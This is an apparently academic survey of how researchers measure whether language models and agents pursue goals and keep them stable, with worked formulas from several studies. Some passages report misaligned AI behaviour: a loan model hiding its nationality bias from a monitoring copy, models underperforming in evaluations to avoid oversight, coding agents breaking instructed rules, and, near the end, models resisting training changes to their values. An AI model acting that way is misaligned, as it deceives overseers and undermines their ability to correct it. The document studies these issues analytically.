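The clumsy route is still strong evidence for an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reaction to walls would rarely have led there. Neither description predicts the random path well, but the method has a weakness in that it must divide all the probability between the two. The result of "about 12 to 1 for a device" therefore means only that the device description predicts the path less badly than the agent description does.

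The answer also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14 on this path, much worse than the device's 64.49. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent's score fell to 30.30, making it by far the better explanation.

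A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a device. If a device can be any computer program, it can be a program that plans the shortest route to the red balloon. Every agent is then also a device, whose description is longer by the fixed amount of code needed for the planner. To distinguish agents from devices, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. They describe the resulting probability as subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

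When a language model seems to pursue a goal, the simpler alternative explanation is often a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door open. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

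Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case with a language model that learned to assess loan applications. It summarised each application for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The researchers rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, and it learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. The model may have been planning to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but think this needs investigation. One could test it by telling the model that there is no monitor and that the second copy ignores tone. If the model believed this, it should start to mention nationality openly if it had been following a plan, and go on as before if it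 only had a habit.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure how much a goal helps an observer predict a system's choices. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on and takes one step.

An observer who thinks the mouse wants cheese also needs to assume something about how good it is at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of skill. For each level, they take the prediction that is otherwise as random as possible, which is where the name *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) comes from. With a single decision, this gives

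predicted probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

where β represents skill. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, setting β to 0 predicts a random choice, and setting it to ln 2 predicts a step towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.

The observer then chooses the level of skill that best predicts what the mouse really does, and compares it with guessing at random:

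MEG = max over β of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)]

where *n* is the number of actions available. For several decisions, one adds up the terms. If the mouse steps towards the cheese with probability *p*, the best prediction is also *p*, so

MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms). A mouse that does so 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The scores measure evidence, so they grow with the number of decisions. Ten perfect choices score 6.9, or odds of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 against chance.

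A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident. To tell whether a system is pursuing something or avoiding it, one needs the signed version they also offer, which makes the score negative when the system does worse than chance. The avoiding mouse would then score −0.69.

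MEG compares a goal with random guessing, which is a much weaker rival than a simple rule. Suppose that the cheese is on the right in 90% of trials and that a mouse always goes right. The cheese goal then scores

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37

which looks like moderate evidence of a taste for cheese. But "it goes right" predicts every step and would score 0.69 on the same scale. If the cheese were always on the right, like the coin in CoinRun's training levels, the two would tie at 0.69. If it were on the right half the time, the cheese goal would score 0. To meet the fourth condition, a goal therefore has to beat the best simple rule the observer can think of, in situations where the two predict different things.

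When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues score the system against a set of candidate goals and take the highest score. Adding candidates can raise this maximum but never lower it, and if the set included utility functions tailored to each system's behavior, every predictable system would score highly, which is Shah's problem again. The observer therefore has to fix the candidates beforehand. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that the candidate goals for a system that follows instructions should refer to the instruction. For example, an assistant that fetches whichever of two files the user names, with each equally likely to be named, scores 0 for the goal "fetch the first file" but 0.69 for "fetch the file the user named".

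### Cheese, stones and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* tests this measure on several awkward cases. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting cheese and the measure cannot distinguish wandering from searching for it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, unless we qualify the definition, it counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything the agent cannot influence.

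MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system always scores 0 for a utility it cannot affect. If every action leads to the same utility, knowing the goal doesn't help predict which action the system will take. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that in this grid 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so the mouse is as goal-directed towards the cheese as it can be. Both sides accept the score but interpret it differently. If MEG measures evidence, a score of 0 means that the observer has learned nothing about whether the mouse wants cheese, which seems right.

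A mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid seems to want cheese. The measure doesn't detect this apparent goal because it calculates utility from the real grid, which has no cheese. An observer could instead use a grid where the cheese might be in any corner, as the mouse seems to expect, but would then be attributing beliefs to the mouse as well as a goal.

A stone that "craves" cheese is easy to exclude because it can do only one thing, so its score cannot exceed ln 1 = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may already cover this case and offer a third example, a mouse that collects black holes and ends up in the black hole whichever way it walks. The mouse scores 0 if only the destination matters, but it can score above 0 if arriving sooner is better, because its choice of direction then makes a difference. They take this as a sign that the answer depends on how we formalise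 the case. But "it wants to end up in the black hole" and "it wants to get there quickly" are different claims, and one can be supported without the other.

A more serious problem is that the causal diagrams behind MEG do not allow cycles, which arise when two agents each observe the other's decision. In the example with two mice, both can smell the cheese and each sees what the other decides. If mouse A walks away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may have anticipated this. Methods from game theory can handle such cycles, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

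One could measure A alone by holding B's behaviour fixed and treating B as part of the environment. This gives a usable score as long as B doesn't change its behaviour in response to A. That assumption would be false for groups such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which kept responding to one another's messages.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe the mouse's goal. It may want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all of these would take it to the same square. An experimenter can separate them by changing the situation:

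| Change | Wants this piece | Wants any cheese | Wants relief from hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the cheese for another piece | Loses interest | Goes to it | Goes to it |
| Swap the cheese for bread | Loses interest | Loses interest | Goes to it |
| Feed the mouse beforehand | Goes to it | Goes to it | Loses interest |

This works for any goals that lead to different behaviour in some situation the experimenter can create, but one can always describe a goal more finely. For example, one could ask whether the mouse would be satisfied by legal ownership of the cheese, or by permission to eat it tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that definitions precise enough to settle all such questions would be impractical. They are right, but people who use the word "goal" rarely need to settle them all. If two descriptions give the same predictions everywhere the mouse will ever go, an observer can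 use either to predict its behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about means and ends. If a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, it must score at least as highly for that variable as for the outcome. A mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain square will look at least as directed towards the square as towards the cheese. An observer therefore needn't wait to see a distant outcome, because a system directed towards an outcome next week must also be directed towards the intermediate variable it acts through tomorrow. But a high score for the square doesn't show that the square is the mouse's final goal.

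### One behaviour, many goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out a system's reward from its behaviour. Its founders, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, showed that observing an agent in a single environment isn't enough to identify its reward, even if the agent always acts optimally. Its behaviour rules out only those rewards for which some other action would have been better. If a mouse chooses cheese over bread, it might value them at 10 and 9, or at 10 and 0, or it might value them equally.

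In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an agent does, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same incentives as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Observers also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to every outcome, since an indifferent agent could behave in any way. Watching the agent in different environments can resolve the remaining ambiguity. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, and observers can't tell whether it also values another square, *y*. When the experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, the agent goes to *y*.

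An experimenter who can build any environment provably needs only a few to measure how much an agent values each state. The first few make the agent choose between pairs of states until its best and worst states are known. Later ones let it either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state if it wins and the worst if it loses. On a scale where the worst state is worth 0, an agent that would rather stay than take a 50% chance of the best state values its current state at more than half as much as the best, and the next gamble can offer 75%. Seven such choices determine the value to within 1% of the scale, and a single environment can offer a gamble for every state at once.

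Few experimenters have so much freedom. When Amin and Singh limited themselves to building walls in a 10 × 10 grid where the highest reward was 10, the best method that used only one maze still got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5. They also assume throughout that the agent acts optimally.

Without that assumption, the problem becomes much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions. They show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

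Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't rule out contrived ones. Suppose someone wins most of their chess games. One explanation is that they want to win and choose good moves. Another is that they want to lose but always choose the move least likely to achieve that. The second explanation reverses both the person's goal and the way they choose moves, which takes only a few extra words to describe, so the two are almost equally simple. They also predict the same moves in every position. Some of the simplest explanations attribute no preferences to the person and just describe what they do.

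These results are a bigger problem for some projects than for others. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to know how an AI could learn what humans want in order to help them, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether the chess player would rather lose. Someone predicting a trained model can use either explanation, because both make the same predictions. MEG gives seeking and avoiding the same score for the same reason, since reversing the signs of both β and the utility leaves every prediction unchanged. Dennett's stance avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the system is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we bring this assumption to the evidence and cannot derive it from behaviour.

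An observer who knows an agent's goal and knows that the agent is rational may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for an agent that has learned exactly what each of its actions does in its training environment. The observer cannot see the agent's *world model*, its beliefs about why its actions have those effects.

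In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and tries to help as many patients as possible. Two in five patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these recover with B, and half recover with A. The AI then treats patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The training data doesn't show how the other three in five would respond once their blood pressure was healthy, so B may not be the better choice for them, even though it worked for every patient whose blood pressure was already healthy.

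Bellot and colleagues calculate the best and worst results that the AI could expect from each treatment. B helps only 2/5 of all patients if none of those other patients would recover, and everyone if all of them would. A helps between 1/5 and 4/5. These ranges overlap, so the AI might rationally prefer either treatment, depending on its world model. If 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, B would help at least 90% and A at most 45% + 10% = 55%. An observer could then be sure that the AI would choose B. How well an observer can predict the AI's choice from a known goal therefore depends on how much of the new situation already occurred in training.

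### Unwilling or unable?

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness (GD) as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give 15 cm, its abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its goal-directedness (GD) is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67. A weak model can score 1 if it does the best it can.

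The tasks used three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves that error, so measuring repeatedly helps the model choose the tallest blocks more reliably. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of them, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction.

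To measure each model's capabilities, the researchers also tested it on the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it did each part as well as it had in the separate tests. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

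Most models performed below their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the smallest shortfalls, which could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Its readings for four of the blocks were within 1.7 cm of each other, too close to order the blocks reliably.

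The models might have done worse on the full tasks because the text was longer. The researchers checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one after another in the same conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

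The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, and in most cases on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that GD measures something about the model that carries over between tasks, although all the tasks involved blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The models are also well behind current ones, so the scores are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to today's agents.

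A low score is hard to interpret because it measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers may have trained these models to answer briefly and finish quickly. If so, a model that measured each block once may have been pursuing speed, and its apparent lack of goal-directedness would be a conflict between goals. A high score can also mislead. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes, models sometimes underperform during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If a model held back on both the separate parts and the full task, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and give it too high a GD.

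Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking abilities into account could deal with the stone and the black hole. The stone's best result is the same as its random result, so its GD is 0/0, which is undefined but at least better than a high score.

### Are goals facts about the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes, and someone has to choose that model. They think no single choice is the correct one, mainly because of the difficulties with granularity and with several agents at once.

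Dennett's followers, called *interpretationists*, can accept nearly all of this and still hold that goals are real. For them, to have a goal is just to behave in ways that the goal predicts well. The observer chooses which goals, simpler rules and situations to consider, but once those choices are fixed, whether a goal predicts well is a matter of fact, just as a car's speed is once a frame of reference is chosen.

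Some answers stay the same under almost any reasonable choice of formal model. The size of a compressed file depends on the program used, but any decent program will shrink a page of repeated words, and none will reliably shrink random digits. Similarly, the thermostat may count as an agent or a device depending on the observer's assumptions, but the triangle that ran in circles would count as a device under most reasonable assumptions. The choice of formal model matters most in close cases, which an observer can identify by trying several models.

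One objection to interpretationism is that if two goals would predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, it implies that there is no fact about which of them the system has. Most people would insist that there is a fact about whether a chess player wants to win or wants to lose but is perfectly bad at it, because they think of wanting as something inside the person. Someone who agrees with Fodor that goals are inner representations could look for the difference in those representations. But the same ambiguity can arise there too, because a network might store a number for each move and choose the highest, or store the negative of that number and choose the lowest. An interpretationist would say that these are two ways of building the same goal.

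## What it takes for a goal to be stable

A *stable goal* is one that stays the same under a stated range of changes. A thermostat set to 65°F, for example, keeps that target through a storm but not when someone turns the dial, so whether its goal is stable depends on which changes we include. Calling a goal stable without giving the range therefore tells readers very little.

Four kinds of change matter most for language models. Take a coding agent that seems to be aiming at working software:

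- *Repeated samples.* The same request can lead to different work by chance. The goal is stable across samples if the agent aims at working software every time.
- *Wordings and contexts.* The goal should survive a rephrased request, another language or an unfamiliar project.
- *A long task.* The agent should still be aiming at working software after hundreds of steps, even if other aims have come up along the way.
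- *Further training.* The goal should still be there after developers have updated the weights.

An agent can be stable in one of these ways but not another. For example, it might start every task with the right goal but always stop pursuing it after an hour.

### Stable goals, behaviour and habits

A stable goal often produces varied behaviour, as when someone driving to the airport takes different roads depending on the traffic. A model's behaviour is perfectly stable if it answers "B" to every question, but that is no reason to think it is pursuing a goal. A comment on the forum post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests that more intelligent things behave in more varied ways because they operate in a wider variety of environments, and that observers may mistake this for incoherence.

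Assistants raise a further difficulty because they take on goals from their prompts. Suppose an assistant is told to manage a fund for profit on Monday and for low emissions on Tuesday, and does so. Neither goal was stable, but the assistant may have a very stable habit of adopting whatever goal the prompt sets. This habit helps us predict what the assistant will do, but it doesn't show that the assistant wants profits. If the assistant wanted profits, it would still favour them to some extent on Tuesday.

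### Asking the same question many times

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the fear of a powerful AI ruthlessly pursuing the wrong goal assumes that the AI would be "supercoherent". Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they are often inconsistent, and their objectives change over time. In a small survey, one group of people ranked various animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey shows how people think about intelligence and coherence, but it doesn't measure either.

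Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure incoherence directly. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and compared the answers with the correct one. The *bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer, and the *variance* is how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. Then

error = bias² + variance

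error-incoherence = variance / error

In the coding tasks, they recorded which of a program's unit tests (small automatic checks) each attempt passed, counting 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The target was 1 on every test. Suppose two agents each attempt a program with ten tests, and both pass five on average:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same five tests | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
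| Passes each test half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first agent always fails five tests and always passes the other five. On the tests it fails, it averages 0, which is 1 below the target, so its squared bias is 1 on those tests and 0 on the rest. The second agent averages 0.5 on every test, so its squared bias is 0.25 and its variance is also 0.25. The two agents perform equally well overall, but only the first fails the same tests every time.

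Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, bugs in real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the split. Across these tasks, a larger share of the models' error came from variance as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

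Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers therefore also split the attempts at each question into those shorter and longer than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

Larger models did not reliably have more consistent errors. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the data for the hardest questions were noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while variance falls only from 0.2 to 0.1, total error drops from 0.6 to 0.2, but error-incoherence, which is variance's share of that total, rises from a third to a half.

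Averaging several answers reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias. With a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4, averaging four answers lowers the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini. But an agent acting in the world often can't average four attempts, because it can't undo its actions.

One study concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. The study tested models from 2025, which are well behind current ones, so its conclusion depends on the trends it found continuing.

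### Scattered answers and scattered goals

Variance in a model's answers to science questions may reflect what the model doesn't know rather than what it is pursuing. A student who guesses differently each time they take an exam is still trying to pass it. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection about bias, arguing that a small model that misses the target because it lacks the ability isn't necessarily pursuing something else. A comment on the post adds that behaving randomly is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player, for example, has to bluff unpredictably, and a measure based on variance could count that as incoherence.

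The measure also depends on the target the experimenter chose. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. If the target is the coin, its failures are very consistent and consist mostly of bias, but if the target is the end of the level, it makes hardly any errors. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias is defined only relative to a target, which is why they chose tasks with clear correct answers. They can therefore show how consistently a model misses the chosen target, but not whether it is pursuing a different one.

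Another commenter thinks the main finding is trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason to expect them to make a model pursue wrong goals more. Suppose an agent always fails one of ten tests and fails each of the others 1% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.08. If a harder task raises the 1% to 20%, error-incoherence rises to 0.51, although the systematic failure is the same. Comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question partly answers this objection because it holds difficulty constant.

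One of the researchers replied in the same discussion that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. This differs from consistency within a single run. An agent might competently pursue a different wrong goal in each run, so that its errors varied across samples even though its goal was stable within each run. The team also replied that this would still be safer than a wrong goal shared by every copy of the model. That seems right in general, since copies with different goals are less likely to help one another, but it is less reassuring if a single run can do serious damage.

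An experimenter could test whether a goal is stable across samples by running the same agent many times with obstacles in different places and checking whether it always reaches the same outcome.

### Do preferences survive a change of wording?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

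They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and the predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The larger the language model, the better such utilities predicted choices that the researchers had not used to fit them.

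The larger models' choices also contained fewer cycles (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, but *z* to *x*). Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced them in less than 1% of triples.

A lack of cycles is limited evidence of a stable goal. A model that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. But its ranking would change if the descriptions were translated. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by questioning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages. They also added typing errors, varied the phrasing, replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions after long passages of unrelated software code. The resulting rankings agreed closely.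 This rules out some shallow rules but not all of them, since a model that ranked outcomes by how pleasant they sound might also pass these checks.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about consistency. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale. They listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number of an option or its full text. They set the models to give their most probable answer so that random sampling would not affect the results.

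All five models changed many of their answers when only the format changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. On a four-point scale, where one step is a third of the range, a model would shift by about that much on average if it moved a third of its answers one step in the same direction. A researcher comparing a model with people in Japan and Brazil could therefore get a different result by reversing the scale.

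The two studies largely measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues compared rankings, while Khan and colleagues measured how far ratings moved. If a change of format raises three ratings from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, each rating has moved by 0.2, but the ranking is the same and the correlation is perfect. Mazeika and colleagues also combined the two orders of each pair, which cancels much of the order effect that Khan and colleagues set out to measure.

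Khan and colleagues report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model is allowed to say that it is indifferent. Forcing a choice can make a slight preference look firm. If a model rates most pairs of options as equal when allowed to, its forced-choice ranking may still be orderly, but that ranking is little evidence of what the model would make an effort to bring about.

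These results reasonably suggest that the larger models had fairly stable rankings of very different outcomes under forced choice, but they do not justify inferring a model's opinion from a single survey question. Both studies relied largely on what models said they preferred. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. The results also don't settle whether a model would act on its preferences over many steps.

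### Keeping a goal over a long task

An agent that starts with the right goal may gradually depart from it, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, it could buy and sell stocks, and every stock served one goal or the other.

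The researchers sent the agent emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about more successful competitors. These messages gave reasons to pursue the other goal but contained no instruction to change. The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such messages. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without the messages and 60% with them, the drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They tested four models, 20 times in each condition.

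When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 steps. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

The agents had more trouble returning to a goal after pursuing another. In this version of the test, they had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents were more likely to keep stocks that no longer suited the goal than to buy more of them.

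Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the original instructions had become too distant. When they replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings. The agents drifted more when the record contained more of these strings, as if they were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

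If agents do copy their earlier replies, that habit can keep their behavior steady in some cases and make them drift from their goal in others. An agent that has bought profitable stocks for 20 quarters and buys them again despite angry emails seems committed to profit. When its instructions then call for lower emissions, the same habit makes it keep buying profitable stocks instead. Resisting pressure is therefore weak evidence of a stable goal unless the agent can also change its actions when the goal requires it.

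### Newer agents, and drift they inherit

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, none of these drifted over 30 steps when given firmly worded instructions to maximise profits.

The researchers then let each model take over from GPT-4o-mini after that older model had drifted for 30 steps. The new agent inherited a portfolio of unsuitable stocks and a record of the purchases. This is a disturbance that an agent controlling the portfolio should correct by selling the stocks. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Versions of the models that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

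Many agents seemed to identify the goal but did not achieve it. In a version with a 32-step first phase devoted to low emissions, most of them put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the stocks they had bought earlier. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated all the drift within the ten steps allowed. Some failures may have come from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini did much better in the takeover experiment when told explicitly that stocks it already held should also serve the goal.

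Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, the agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while other messages pressured it to treat the sickest first. Among the newer models that took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues think the most likely reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, though the models may also give some values more weight than others.

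Another of their experiments helps distinguish a stable goal from a habit of adopting goals. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profits, which might look like a stable desire for profit.

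A separate test makes that explanation unlikely for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the standard version was instructed to pursue profits and a user immediately asked for low emissions, it usually did what the user wanted. It was evidently not attached to profit, so in the first experiment it more likely followed the pattern of its earlier actions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to their original instructions in every run of this test, and switched when those instructions changed. They seem to have a stable habit of pursuing whatever goal their instructions set.

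### When the instructions conflict with a model's values

An agent may also abandon the goal in its prompt because training has given it other preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 for this. Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the agent to pass on users' records without making them anonymous, because anonymous records were less useful for analysis. The researchers added comments to the code that opposed the rule, some as friendly suggestions and others as warnings about legal penalties. They ran each combination ten times, with and without the comments, and also tested the reversed rules.

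GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule to keep records identifiable when there were no comments, but it broke the rule nearly every time when there were comments about privacy. In another experiment, it at first followed a rule to save time by skipping a security check, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. It drifted little when the rules favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Haiku 4.5 also gave up the rule against privacy under pressure, while Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes moved away from privacy when the comments favoured usefulness.

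One could say that GPT-5 mini's goal was unstable, because it stopped doing what its instructions required. One could also say that it has a stable preference for security and privacy, which the comments gave it a chance to act on. Only the second description predicts the direction of the drift.

But the agent may have believed the comments. A warning that regulators have found a serious breach is a good reason to stop exposing personal data, and a careful employee might also break the rule. It is hard to write an equally good reason for weakening privacy, so part of the asymmetry may come from the arguments rather than the agent's preferences. An experimenter could test this by having the agent check whether the warning is real. An agent that broke the rule only because it believed the warning should follow the rule again after finding that the warning is false.

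GPT-5-mini resisted 30 steps of pressure in the investment fund but gave way within nine programming tasks. The settings differ in many respects, so both results can be correct. To assess the claim that GPT-5-mini keeps its goals, one needs to know which goals and what kind of pressure it refers to.

### Further training

The weights were fixed in these experiments on long tasks. When developers train a model further, its goals may persist only because the updates do not act on them, as when CoinRun training continues with the coin always beside the wall.

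A goal could also survive because the model acts to preserve it. Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of this in models' responses. They added to their list outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later be reversed. Larger models tended more strongly to rate these outcomes poorly when the reversal affected a strong preference. The researchers caution that this does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

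A model's preferences can be consistent and still change when training targets them. "Utility Engineering" describes an experiment in which a language model was trained to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political bias decreased, including in situations it had not been trained on.

Stronger evidence would come from a model that acts to protect its preferences. According to Arike and colleagues, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Opus and other models by Greenblatt and colleagues found that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

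When a model acts to protect a preference from being changed by training, the behaviour is hard to explain as a simple habit. It may bring no benefit in the current task, and may even require the model to do worse at it. It makes sense if the model has a goal about the future and can predict that training would stop it from pursuing that goal. The goal then explains an action that we would not predict from a rule such as "refuse this kind of request". The preference also becomes something like a controlled variable, because the model acts to counter the changes that training would make to it.

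There are several other possible explanations. The model may be playing a character, since its training text contains many stories about machines that refuse to change. It may object to any change, even one that would strengthen its preferences, and so be protecting its present state rather than a particular goal. Or it may be reacting to certain words in the description of the training. If it acts this way only in some runs, the tendency itself may not be stable.

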